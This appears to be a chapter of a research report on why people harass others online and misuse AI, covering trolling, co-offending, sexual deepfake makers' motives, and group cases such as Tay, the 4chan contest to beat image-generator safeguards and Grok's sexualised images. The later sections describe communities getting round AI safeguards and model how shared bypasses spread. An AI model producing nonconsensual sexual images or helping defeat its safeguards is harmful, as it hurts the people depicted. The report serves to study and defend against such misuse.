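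The findings conflict partly because the studies use "trolling" to mean different things. Cheng and colleagues counted swearing, sarcasm and irrelevant remarks, which helps explain why a third of the comments qualified as trolling even in the friendliest condition. Buckels and colleagues describe trolls who upset people for fun, a description that hardly fits someone who snaps at a stranger after failing a quiz.

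The CNN analysis also probably underestimates the role of character. Cheng and colleagues left banned users out of most of it, although many of them were obvious trolls. They also couldn't measure mood directly, so they inferred it from whether other users had flagged the person's latest comments elsewhere. That makes it hard to tell a committed troll from someone in a temporary bad mood. Neither team can say how much trolling each cause explains, and both could be right about the same discussion. Someone who enjoys cruelty may write the first nasty comment, and people in a bad mood may write many of the nasty replies that follow.

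People can copy others even when nobody is watching. In *How Little Does It Take to Trigger a Peer Effect?*, Engel ran an anonymous experiment with real payments, and participants broke an arbitrary rule more when more of their peers broke it. A pupil who makes a fake after seeing others do so may just have learned that people do such things, so a defender shouldn't assume that he wants approval.

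### Outrage and rank

Many people who join a pile-on don't think of themselves as trolls, because they believe the target has done something wrong. Someone accuses her of breaking the community's moral rules, an account with a large following repeats the accusation, and its followers send her insults or threats. Each message punishes her, and a public one also shows others that the sender is on the right side. The sender therefore gets a reward from an audience, though it has more to do with belonging than with status. The target may then stop posting, which is a practical result some senders wanted.

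Interviews with 28 people who had experienced online harassment and nine who worked on safety at social platforms support this account. Attempts to recruit harassers failed, perhaps because people who feel justified don't regard what they did as harassment. The evidence about their motives is therefore second-hand.

Outrage, cruelty and performing for the community lead to different predictions about when a harasser will stop. An outraged person should stop, and perhaps apologise, on learning that the accusation was false. A sadist would continue as long as the target reacted. Someone performing for the community would stop when it lost interest, whether or not the accusation was true.

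The best evidence on status and aggression comes from schools. In *Status struggles*, Faris and Felmlee (2011) measured pupils' status by how central they were in their school's friendship network, and their aggression by how many classmates they had hit, threatened, spread rumours about or shut out in the past three months. Pupils who gained status later became more aggressive, until they neared the top. Outcasts were not responsible for most of the aggression.

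The American Sociological Association's *Popular kids -- but not the most popular -- more likely to torment peers* (2011) covers 3,722 pupils at 19 schools in North Carolina. Aggression peaked at about the 98th percentile of status, where pupils victimised 28 per cent more classmates than those at the very bottom and 40 per cent more than those at the very top. So the most popular pupils were slightly less aggressive than the least popular. Faris suggested that pupils at the bottom lack the power to get away with cruelty, while those at the top don't need it and might look insecure if they used it. He also allowed that the most popular may simply be gentler.

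*Social goals and gains of adolescent bullying and aggression* combines 148 samples totaling 164,143 people aged 8 to 20. It separates wanting to get ahead of others from wanting to get along with them, roughly the distinction between status and belonging. Adolescents who wanted to get ahead were somewhat more aggressive, and aggressive adolescents tended to be more popular but less liked. Wanting to get along had no significant link with aggression. At school, aggression therefore seems more closely tied to the desire for status than to the desire to belong.

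These are correlations, so popular pupils might bully because they can get away with it. To see which came first, Wegge, Vandebosch and colleagues, in *Popularity through online harm*, surveyed 154 pupils aged 12 to 14 twice, eight months apart. Pupils who bullied others online later became more popular in their classmates' eyes, but those who bullied in traditional ways did not. A bigger audience might explain the difference, but a single year group is weak evidence. Wiertsema, Vrijen and colleagues (2023), in *Bullying perpetration and social status in the peer group*, warn that the link between bullying and status varies with the kind of status and between primary and secondary schools.

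### Why young people offend together

Criminologists call committing a crime with others co-offending, and it is common among teenagers. *Co-Offender Influences on Criminal Careers* (Reiss, 1986) reports that offending alone is fairly rare among juveniles, rises sharply at 15 or 16, and becomes the main form of offending at about 20. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Crime Statistics Agency (2017) found that 56.1 per cent of young offenders in 2016 had a record of offending with someone else, down from 62.6 per cent in 2007. A study for the US National Institute of Justice found that about 40 per cent of juvenile offenders in one urban area committed most of their crimes with others. Children of 13 and under were more likely to do so than 16- and 17-year-olds.

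Such figures need care because a count of offenders makes young people look responsible for more crime than they are. If three boys steal one bicycle, there are three offenders but one crime. Group crimes may also be more likely to come to police attention, according to evidence cited in *Can the group disincentivize offending?* (McGloin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021).

People are bolder in groups, partly because they feel safer. McGloin and Thomas (2016), in *Incentives for Collective Deviance*, asked two samples of students (396 and 263) to imagine taking part in a crime, and randomly varied how many other people were involved. The larger the group, the less the students expected to be punished or face bad social consequences. They also expected more of two rewards in larger groups.

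Companions also pass on skills. *Peer Influence and Delinquency* (McGloin and Thomas, 2019) describes the criminologist Edwin Sutherland's theory that people learn crime from one another, both the techniques, such as how to throw a punch or hot-wire a car, and the attitudes that justify using them. In the pupil's chat, a friend might explain which app will accept the photo.

Friends also serve as an audience and can keep a lookout. The same review covers work by D. Wayne Osgood and colleagues, who argue that teenagers get into trouble when they spend time together without adults, even if their friends are generally law-abiding. In research reviewed in *Predicting the Thrill*, adolescents report finding crime more thrilling in company, and *The developing adolescent brain* notes that the mere presence of peers can weaken their control over impulses. In *The social dynamics of adolescent co-offending*,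 15 boys aged 14 to 17 described their different roles as instigator, follower or group member.

Some criminologists doubt that companions cause people to offend. Travis Hirschi argued that young people with weak ties to family and school are likely both to break the law and to become friends with one another, so the friendships don't explain the offending. McGloin and Thomas argue in their review that friends can still supply a motive to someone whose weak ties already left them free to offend. In their experiments, they randomly assigned the size of the group each student imagined, which helps rule out Hirschi's explanation for the results.

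*Co-offending and age-crime curve* proposes that teenagers are more likely than adults to commit crimes in groups because they are more extroverted. That might explain why young offenders so often act with others, but it doesn't explain why students expected less punishment when the imagined group was larger.

### The excuses people use

In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept ordinary morality but use excuses to set it aside temporarily. They called these excuses techniques of neutralisation and described five.

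| Technique | What the pupil might tell himself |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Everyone was posting, and I got carried away." |
| Denial of injury | "It's only a picture." |
| Denial of the victim | "She had it coming after what she said about us." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The teachers laugh at people too." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "My friends were in on it, and I wasn't going to let them down." |

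People can easily pick up such excuses in a group chat, where the first person to post may supply one for everybody else. An outraged harasser depends heavily on denial of the victim. The trolls in Buckels's later work, who played down the harm they enjoyed, seem to have used denial of injury. A questionnaire can't easily establish whether people thought of the excuse before the act or invented it afterwards. The timing matters because an excuse thought of beforehand may make the act possible, while a later one only makes it easier to live with.

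### How a campaign grows

An invented case shows how these causes could combine. A forum for fans of a racing game has a few hundred regulars. A well-known member accuses a player called Dana of cheating in a charity tournament and posts a link to her profile. Most members have never heard of Dana, but the post gives them someone to target and a reason to do it.

The first reply is a doctored picture of her in prison uniform. It gets sixty likes and no objections, so everyone reading can see that this kind of reply wins approval. If Cheng and colleagues are right, further abuse is now more likely even from people who don't enjoy cruelty, especially if they have had a bad day.

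By ten o'clock people have posted thirty prison jokes, and the thirty-first gets no likes. Anyone who wants to be noticed has to go further. One man uses an image generator to make a picture of Dana sobbing in a cell. When somebody else outdoes him, the first man finds the phone number of the shop where she works and posts it.

Dana receives 400 messages that night from 200 people. Each person sent two, and can tell themselves that two messages never ruined anyone's life. Responsibility for the calls to the shop is also divided, between the man who found and posted its number and the others who called it.

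The evidence is better for the early steps than for the escalation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, later comments were not significantly more likely to be trolling than earlier ones, but raters judged only whether a comment was trolling, not how vicious it was. Someone could test the idea by scoring how vicious each post is in a set of real campaigns and checking whether posts get harsher once the old jokes stop earning likes.

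### Is status just another benefit?

Many economists and criminologists would explain Dana's case with rational-choice theory, in which people offend when they expect to gain more than they lose. The gain doesn't have to be money, so likes count if a forum member enjoys getting them. If the theory already covers likes, status may not need special treatment. Hoeben and Thomas, in *Peers and offender decision-making*, discuss how to combine research on peers with research on decisions to offend.

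The objection is right that the theory has room for status. But adding an audience changes the sum. If *n* people are already taking part, the value of joining them is roughly

value of joining = *b* + *r*(*n*) − *p*(*n*) × *c* − *s*(*n*)

where *b* is the private benefit, *r* the reward from the audience, *p* the chance of punishment, *c* the penalty and *s* the social cost, such as lost respect. A burglar who works alone and tells nobody can ignore *n*. For the forum member, everything except *b* and *c* depends on what other people are doing.

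As a result, people who would never act alone may act in a group. McGloin and colleagues asked 1,966 students at three universities to imagine that a concert had ended early without refunds, and that people in a crowd of 100 might start taking food and drink from the stalls. Only 4.2 per cent said they would steal if nobody else did, but 43.4 per cent said they would once enough others had started. If the researchers had asked only whether students would steal alone, they would have missed more than nine in ten of those willing to steal.

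A crowd can also put people off taking part. In a second imagined scene, a stranger shoved someone in a group of about ten people. Of the students who were willing to fight him, 68 per cent said they would stop if enough others joined in, on average once four or five people were fighting. Of those willing to steal, only 28 per cent said they would change their minds in this way. Status may not be the reason, since the students may have pictured the fight turning dangerous. They were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often get wrong.

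Repetition reduces the reward more when people act for laughs than when they act for money. A thief can steal the same model of phone ten times and make roughly the same money each time, but an audience hardly laughs at the tenth copy of a joke. Someone who wants laughs is therefore likely to escalate, find a new audience or get bored, and a wish for money would not predict any of these.

The effect of social pressure also depends on who applies it. Montgomery, Barnum and Pogarsky (2025), in *Interpersonal influences on offending decisions*, had 1,446 American adults imagine that they might drive drunk or get into a bar fight while a friend or a stranger commented on the likely consequences. Comments about arrest had similar effects whoever made them, but comments about social consequences had a far larger effect when they came from a friend. The paper also describes work by Thomas and Nguyen,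 who found that peers had more influence when people stood to lose status than when they stood to miss a chance to gain it. This applied to both breaking and following rules, so fear of losing status could lead a pupil to post the fake or keep him from posting it.

An economist could include all of this in the formula and still call it rational choice. But the formula would then describe a crowd, and predictions about a crowd can differ sharply from predictions about the same people deciding alone. McGloin and colleagues use the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea of a person's threshold, which is the share of others who must act before that person will join in.

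Ten members of Dana's forum might each have a different threshold, measured as the number of people who must already be abusing her before that member joins in. The first member's threshold is zero, the second's is one, and so on up to the tenth, whose threshold is nine. The first starts abusing her, the others join one by one, and all ten end up taking part. But if the second member goes to bed early, the third sees only one abuser instead of the two he needs, so neither he nor anyone after him joins in. That one absence cuts the number of abusers from ten to one, whereas it would have cut it only to nine if all ten had decided independently.

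## Why do people make sexual deepfakes of people they know?

Researchers know more about the motives behind sexual deepfakes than behind any other AI misuse, because they have asked some of the makers directly. Makers mostly say they were curious about the technology and wanted to impress or amuse friends. A sizeable minority wanted to ruin someone's reputation or make money. People who keep the images for private sexual use are harder to find, so the research probably undercounts them.

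### What ten makers told interviewers

In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 Australian adults: 10 perpetrators and 15 victims. A recruitment company found them by inviting people on its database. The perpetrators were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, and all ten had both made and shared images.

The researchers identified four motives: money, curiosity, the desire to cause harm, and "peer reinforcement", meaning encouragement from friends. Only victims mentioned money and only perpetrators mentioned curiosity, while both groups mentioned the other two.

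A man the researchers call Luca made sexual pictures and videos of his male friends with other men for their stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. He enjoyed being the centre of attention and felt pressure to perform for the group. Idris made pictures of a friend whom others already teased for seeming gay, to amuse people. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's former girlfriend. They took the originals from her account on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual images. A couple of members raised concerns, but the rest decided that she was an acceptable target because she had posted the originals herself.

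Others talked about the technology. Nova described a small, godlike thrill at being able to create such a thing. Curiosity was especially common among perpetrators over 35, who had grown up without these tools, but it was rarely anyone's only motive. It is a good explanation for opening the app, but not for choosing a friend's photo and sending the result to a group chat. Someone who just wants to know what the app can do could use a photo of himself, and would find out as soon as the picture appeared on the screen.

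All ten had shared their images, which suggests that an audience matters a great deal, though the sample may exaggerate this. People who had made images without sharing them were eligible too, but someone who has kept such images secret has little reason to tell a recruitment company about them.

### Why friends praised the maker's skill

Seven of the ten perpetrators had also shared real intimate images without consent, so some could compare the two. When Louis showed his friends real pictures of women he had slept with, he was boasting of a conquest. He called the picture a trophy, and his friends gave him high fives. When he showed them deepfakes, they were in awe and asked how he had made them. He said he took pride in the deepfake itself, and nobody told him not to send it.

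Flynn and colleagues connect this with earlier research on "upskirting", secretly taking photos up women's skirts, which found that viewers praised the photographer's craftsmanship. In both cases, admiring the technique let the group treat the woman as raw material.

The change from conquest to skill makes sense because a real image suggests to a man's friends that he had some access to the woman, while a fake shows only that he had a photo of her and a suitable tool. Nygård, Nysæter and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Nonconsensual Intimate Image Sharing*, reviewed 68 studies and concluded that such sharing is mainly a form of male bonding. Boys and men swapped pictures of women like trading cards, and their friends rewarded them with praise and respect. Users of some forums valued images shared without consent far more than images women had made to sell, perhaps because the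 nonconsensual images seemed authentic and hard to get. A deepfake is neither, so its maker needs to earn admiration in some other way, such as by showing skill.

Skill may not earn makers praise for long. Luca searched for a website and uploaded a picture, and friends who know it is that easy are unlikely to be in awe. If makers mainly want praise for their skill, they should lose interest as the tools improve, or move on to something harder, such as convincing video. If they mainly want laughs at the target's expense, easier tools should attract more of them, and their choice of target and scene should matter more than the quality of the picture. The pupil with his picture of a sobbing classmate wants laughs, so better apps would encourage him. Researchers could test these predictions by interviewing new makers every year or two.

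### How common each motive is

Ten interviews can't show how common a motive is. The best figures come from a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, published in 2026, of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2 per cent of respondents admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes without consent.

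People who had made images most often said that they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off. Those who had shared them most often said that they did it for fun or as a joke. Smaller shares gave the reasons that a threat model would normally include:

| Reason | People who made images | People who shared images |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy the target's reputation | 22% | 26% |
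| Financial gain | 12% | 20% |

These two reasons account for at most 34 per cent of makers and 46 per cent of sharers, since some people may have given both. A threat model that included only blackmailers and people out to ruin someone would leave out about two-thirds of the makers and more than half of the sharers.

Showing off was a leading reason for making the images, not just for sharing them, which suggests that many makers already have an audience in mind when they open the app.

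According to Hedrih, the survey found a rate of abuse of 6.1 per cent in the UK, 3.5 per cent in Australia and 2.6 per cent in the US. Each country supplied about 2,400 respondents, so the overall rate should be about 4.1 per cent, not the reported 3.2. The lower figure is probably not a misprint, because Döring and Le (2026) also give it. The researchers may have weighted each country by its population. With roughly 265 million adults in the US, 55 million in the UK and 21 million in Australia, the weighted average is 3.2 per cent. If so, the overall figure mostly describes Americans, whose rate is less than half the British one.

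The motive percentages come from a small part of the sample. Between about 230 and 300 respondents admitted any of this behaviour, depending on which overall rate is right, and not all of them had made images. If 150 had, the figure of 22 per cent for wanting to destroy a reputation would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The ranking of motives is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

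Earlier research on intimate images supports the ranking. Six of the studies that Nygård and colleagues reviewed asked people why they shared such images without consent. Between 22 and 62 per cent said amusement, and between 5 and 44 per cent said showing off. Only 1 to 7 per cent gave malice, spite or revenge as a reason. Men were more likely than women to say they were showing off. Another review, *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Associated Factors*, describes a study in which men agreed more than women that sharing these images would raise their social status.

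These studies found much less malice than Umbach and colleagues did. The wording may partly explain the difference, since a person can want to damage someone's reputation without thinking of it as revenge. The effort involved may also matter. Anyone can forward a picture they receive without much thought, and in one of the six studies 48 per cent of sharers blamed carelessness. Making a deepfake takes more intention, because the maker has to choose a person, find a photo and open a tool. People with a grudge may therefore make up a larger share of deepfake makers than of people who forward real images.

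The review found mixed results on whether perpetrators are unusually narcissistic, psychopathic or otherwise unpleasant. Its most consistent finding was that perpetrators were more likely than other people to have had their own intimate images shared without consent, which held in all 14 studies that examined the question. This fits the idea that such images are common in some social circles better than the idea that a few sadists prey on everyone else. But it can't explain why only some members of a circle share them.

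### Private sexual use

The obvious rival explanation is that people make sexual images because they find them arousing. Only 2 to 7 per cent of perpetrators in the six studies of motives gave a sexual reason, but those studies asked about sharing. Someone who wants a picture for his own sexual use doesn't have to send it to anybody, so a study of sharers would mostly miss him.

Some people seem to make sexual deepfakes of people they know in secret. Döring and Le quote a Reddit user who had discovered that their boyfriend was making them of their friends and family. According to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed, the same researchers' wider study of Reddit posts found that perpetrators often targeted people in their close social circles. It also found a connection with pornography use that people described as compulsive. Reddit posts are a skewed sample, because people tend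 to write them when something has gone wrong, but some describe images that the maker meant to keep secret.

*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) draws on interviews with 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Participants were recruited mostly from an online community that bans sexual images of real people made without their consent, and much of what they made was fictional. Three still disclosed making such images, but none described targeting someone they knew.

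Their reasons varied. One was bored with pornography and wanted to try something new. He trained a small add-on that lets an image model reproduce a celebrity's face, then posted it online because nobody else had made one of her. Another trained an add-on on a stranger's face for a paying client and never asked what the client did with it. The last, who tests AI safeguards professionally, posted sexual images of public figures and claimed to be warning people that the model was unsafe. His posts contained little more than the model's name, which makes the claim hard to believe.

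The clearest case involving acquaintances is second-hand. One participant described a friend who made realistic anime-style sexual images of people he knew, and explained that this was the next best thing when a man couldn't be with his crush. The motive was sexual, but the habit was not entirely private, since the participant knew how good the likenesses were.

The man who posted the celebrity add-on also shows how sexual and social motives can combine. He began by looking for new pornography for himself and ended up contributing to a community. If he couldn't have posted the add-on, he might still have made it, but other people couldn't have used it to produce unlimited images of the same woman.

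Arousal probably explains much of the making of deepfakes for private use, though no survey has measured how common that is. It is a less convincing explanation for sharing. Hedrih reports that in the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 56 per cent of sharers had shared fakes of men and 41 per cent fakes of women. Some of the sharers may have been attracted to the men in the pictures, but Luca's stag-party pictures suggest another explanation, that a group of men can find it funny to humiliate one of their own.

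### Revenge and control

All the perpetrators who told Flynn and colleagues they wanted to cause harm had targeted a current or former partner, or someone who had rejected them. Eugene, whose boyfriend had cheated on him and left, set up fake profiles of the man on three dating apps and filled them with sexual deepfakes. He said his ex deserved it and that he wouldn't do it to just anyone. When Jesse's relationship with a woman who worked for him ended, he posted deepfakes of her in WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace and in another that included her adult daughter.

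These men needed an audience for reasons other than approval. Jesse chose viewers whose shock would hurt the woman most. A person who starts out wanting revenge can also come to enjoy the attention, as Jesse seems to have done. He called the pictures "art" and talked about the reactions and long conversations they provoked.

Victims described control as a motive more often than perpetrators did. Stella's partner made deepfakes of her as she was leaving him, and she believed he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family and keep his power over her. If an abuser uses the images to stop a partner from leaving, his motive is instrumental. Victims' accounts are valuable here because abusers may not recognise or admit this motive. But victims have to infer it, and someone who has been humiliated may mistake spite for a plan.

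Revenge may be more common than the interviews suggest. Flynn and colleagues found few cases involving partners, but they suspect this was because of how they recruited interviewees. In the three-country survey, current and former partners were the most frequent targets. However, a fake of a partner could also be an experiment or a joke rather than revenge, since people have plenty of photos of their partners to use.

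### Extortion and paid work

Four of the 15 victims described extortion. In a typical case, the victim had a friendly video call with someone they had met online. Soon afterwards, that person sent them sexual deepfakes of themselves and threatened to send the images to their Facebook friends unless they paid. One man refused, and at least one of his friends received the image.

None of the ten perpetrators mentioned money, but this is weak evidence of how common extortion is, because extortionists have good reason to avoid researchers and may live in another country. In the three-country survey, 12 per cent of makers and 20 per cent of sharers cited financial gain, so some people do have this motive.

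Some of them may not have been extortionists, since people also pay for deepfakes. A participant in the study by Mink and colleagues turned down a customer who wanted sexual images of a relative, possibly his mother or sister. The developer of another image tool said users asked him for an undressing feature more than anything else, and he refused to add one. Makers who accept such jobs want money, while their customers may want arousal, revenge or something to show their friends. A defender who looked only at the maker would find a financial motive and miss why the customer ordered the picture.

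Extortion is a serious threat, but it explains little about why people target friends and classmates. The extortionists in these interviews had met their victims online and wanted money from them before anyone else saw the picture. The pupil demands nothing and wants his friends to see the picture straight away.

### How far the findings apply to teenagers

Nearly all of this evidence about deepfakes comes from adults. The perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed were almost 37 on average. Umbach and colleagues asked respondents only about what they had done since turning 18 to people who were also over 18. Neither study would include a fifteen-year-old who makes fakes of his classmates.

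Common Sense Media's *Teens and Explicit Deepfakes in the Age of AI* reports a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Nearly half had seen AI-generated explicit material, and a quarter of those, or roughly one in eight of all respondents, said that it depicted them or someone they knew. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the child-protection charity Thorn, found that 10 per cent of American teenagers knew someone who had been targeted and 6 per cent had been targeted themselves.

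These figures show that the problem is widespread, but not why teenagers make the images. Thorn suggests sexual curiosity, peer pressure and bullying. These reasons are plausible, but they come from the report's background discussion, not its survey.

The research on sharing intimate images includes children as young as 11, but most of those studies concern real images rather than deepfakes. Most of the evidence about deepfakes comes from people old enough to be the pupil's parents. Amusement and showing off are prominent motives in both bodies of research, so they are likely motives for teenagers who make deepfakes too. The balance of motives could still differ, because teenagers may have more sexual curiosity than a man of 37 and they see their audience at school every day.

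### "It was only a joke"

The makers seem to know that sexual deepfakes can hurt people. Among the 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in Thorn's survey, 84 per cent believed these images harm the person depicted. The perpetrators who spoke to Flynn and colleagues often agreed in general but made an exception for themselves. Idris thought a fake was harmful if its maker was malicious and tried to make it look real, and harmless if it was clearly a joke. Sykes and Matza would have called this denial of injury.

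Some victims also describe the abuse as a joke. Emilia, whose image people shared, didn't think the man responsible had meant to destroy her, and called it a stupid joke that went too far. Flynn and colleagues suggest that playing down the abuse may help victims cope with it. A victim calling it a joke is therefore weak evidence that it did little harm.

Researchers have good reason to be wary when people say they made a deepfake "for fun" or "as a joke." Those motives are far less shameful than wanting to ruin somebody, so some people with worse motives will claim them. These answers also leave unclear whether the makers meant anyone else to laugh. Showing off is less flattering to admit, so its high ranking among makers' stated motives is harder to dismiss as an excuse.

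But an excuse can also be true. Luca's friends probably did laugh, and he probably did make the pictures for that reason. His account fits what he did with them, since he made them for parties where the target was the guest of honour. Jesse would have been hard to believe if he had called his pictures a joke, because he showed them to the woman's colleagues and her daughter. Researchers could check such claims by asking who received the image, whether the target was meant to see it, and what the maker did when the target objected.

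Perpetrators who say they were joking rarely have to defend that excuse to anyone in authority. None of the ten perpetrators had faced legal consequences. Three victims tried to report the abuse, but the police took no action, advising one to change her phone number and telling another to delete the photo. If the law required proof of malice, even police who took every complaint seriously would have trouble, because so many perpetrators could truthfully say they only wanted a laugh. Nygård and colleagues therefore advise against laws that cover only malicious or vengeful sharing.

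## What changes when misusing AI becomes a group game?

People who make sexual deepfakes of someone they know often do it for an audience of a few friends. In other cases of AI misuse, strangers take part in something like a game. They share a challenge, copy one another, compare results and reward the best attempts with praise, laughter or likes, without needing written rules or a score. There is good evidence of what people did in four large cases, but much less of why they did it.

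### Four cases

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it in public. Users soon got it to post inflammatory messages, and Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours. By then Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, though many were probably harmless. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", which made the company look less bad than admitting to careless design would have. We can only guess at the users' motives. Many probably enjoyed making a big company's chatbot publicly embarrass its owner, but some may have believed what they got it to post.

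The second case began on 6 January 2024, when a sexual AI image of the singer Taylor Swift appeared in a thread on 4chan. Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, found that the thread's users were competing to get commercial image generators to produce such images of famous women. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that the images reached the messaging app Telegram 11 days later and X a day after that. One stayed on X for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says*.

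X blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. Microsoft strengthened its safeguards, while OpenAI said its tools had not made the images. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* describes how fans flooded X with more flattering pictures of her. Many other women appeared in the 4chan community's pictures more often than Swift did, and few of them had fans who could respond this way.

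The thread contains some direct evidence of motive. Users complimented one another's pictures and asked for the wording that had produced them. Graphika concluded that the challenge of beating the safeguards drove the group, and that players saw each new restriction as another obstacle. One user complained that a picture showed a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude, but he may have been disappointed at losing the game or may just have wanted a nude picture.

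Taking part in the third case required no skill. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. It replies publicly when X users address it. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women.

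The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, so the estimate for children could be off by about a fifth through chance alone. The group also counted images of anybody in swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself.

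X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and tightened it again on 14 January, but Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Several governments opened investigations. Both estimates come from counting pictures, and nobody asked the users what they wanted. Since the requests and results were public, a user could entertain his followers, humiliate the woman or do both. But Grok was also free and easy to access, which may have been reason enough to use it for someone who only wanted the picture.

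The last case is a prank in which people used AI to add a homeless man to photos of their own homes, then sent the pictures to relatives as if he had got in. It was circulating by early October 2025. Police1's *'AI homeless man prank'* describes two resulting emergency calls in Round Rock, Texas, and another in Poole, England. The OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025) reports that Irish police were also responding to hoaxes by 3 October. The OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025) records the trend in China later that month.

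Police1 reports that a TikTok search for how to do the prank returned 19.7 million posts, though that count probably includes many unrelated videos. Police mostly responded with warnings. In Salem, Massachusetts, they warned that a false emergency call could lead to up to two and a half years in jail.

The motive is clearer here than in the other cases because the pranksters recorded their relatives' panic and posted it for entertainment and "likes" (Najib, 2025, *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank*). We can only guess whether they foresaw that someone would call the police, but some posted clips of officers arriving at the door, so at least a few were happy to use the result.

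### People who test AI for fun

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make chatbots break their rules. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

Most did it for fun, and curiosity was another common motive. One described getting stuck for an hour or two on something he hadn't really meant to try. Many were also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in the open. Others did it for a living or hoped to.

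When the researchers asked about outside rewards, many people mentioned social credit. One recalled that about 100,000 people had seen a joke ChatGPT wrote for him. Another, a former improv comedian, considered publishing the result and answering the replies part of the play. People might not have mentioned social credit if they hadn't been asked, either because it mattered little or because it is embarrassing to admit to.

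The interviewees belonged to a loose community spread over Twitter, Reddit and private chat groups. One estimated that the active core was about a dozen people on Twitter, who passed the same idea back and forth like improvisers. They were careful to credit one another. Only one remembered any criticism, from someone who thought publicising bypasses encouraged others to use them.

Everyone Inie and colleagues interviewed said they meant no harm. However, the researchers included the absence of malice in their definition of the activity and recruited people who shared their results openly. The interviews therefore explain why well-meaning people enjoy breaking safeguards, but they can't be used to estimate what share of safeguard-breakers are well-meaning.

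One interviewee separated play from harm by asking who else was affected. If a private chatbot says something rude and only the person who provoked it sees the reply, it hardly matters. If someone tricks a social media bot into insulting other people, they are trolling those people through the bot. By this test, it is play to get a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead, a challenge that came up in the interviews. Finding that a shop's chatbot reveals customers' addresses and reporting this to the shop is useful security testing. Posting the addresses would be harmful, even if the same curiosity had led to the discovery.

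The 4chan contestants enjoyed a similar challenge, but each win produced a sexual picture of a woman who had not agreed to it, which did harm even before anyone shared the picture.

### How sharing changes the odds

An invented example shows what a group adds when a safeguard is hard to beat. Suppose that each attempt has a chance *p* of one in 1,000 of getting round it. Over *n* attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

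A person who makes 20 attempts has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If 300 people make 20 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 99.8 per cent.

The chance that at least one of those 300 people finds a bypass would still be 99.8 per cent if they had never met, but only about six of them would have one. In a group, whoever succeeds first can post the bypass for all 300 to use, so about fifty times as many people have one. The game may also prompt most of the attempts, since few people would fail 19 times in private and try again.

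The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, but real attempts may not be. If the 300 copy one another enough that they try only 200 different ideas between them, their chance of a success drops to about 18 per cent. If they learn from near misses, *p* rises as they go and they succeed sooner. The developer may also notice the attempts and change the safeguard halfway through.

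A subtler failure occurs when nobody knows how good the safeguard is. Suppose it is equally likely that nothing the group thinks of will break it or that each attempt has a one-in-500 chance of success. One person's chance over 20 attempts is still about 2 per cent, but the group's chance falls from 99.8 to about 50 per cent. A developer who tested the safeguard only on people working alone could not tell these situations apart.

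After the first success, total harm depends on how fast the bypass spreads and how soon the developer fixes it. The table counts user-days, where one user-day is one person having a working bypass for one day. Each scenario starts with one user, and the number of users then stays the same, doubles every two days or doubles every day.

| Developer fixes it after | Finder keeps it secret | Users double every two days | Users double every day |
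|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 8 days | 8 | 30 | 255 |
| 12 days | 12 | 126 | 4,095 |

If each user makes one harmful picture a day, the number of pictures made each day equals the number of users. Fixing the bypass after four days instead of eight halves the harm if the person who found it keeps it secret, but prevents 94 per cent of the harm if the number of users doubles daily. Real growth would slow once everyone interested had the bypass. Some bypasses also stop working without a deliberate fix, and Inie and colleagues' interviewees found that what worked one day might fail the next.

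Fixing an image generator doesn't remove the pictures that already exist. The Swift image with 45 million views could have kept spreading even if every image generator had become perfectly safe that morning.

The arithmetic applies best to the Swift contest, because its players faced safeguards that often held. It hardly applies to the prank, since an ordinary image tool will add a man to a sofa for anyone who asks. Grok's users in January 2026 also mostly had no safeguards to get around. In those two cases people passed on the idea of doing it, which a developer can't patch.

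### Why waves rise and fade

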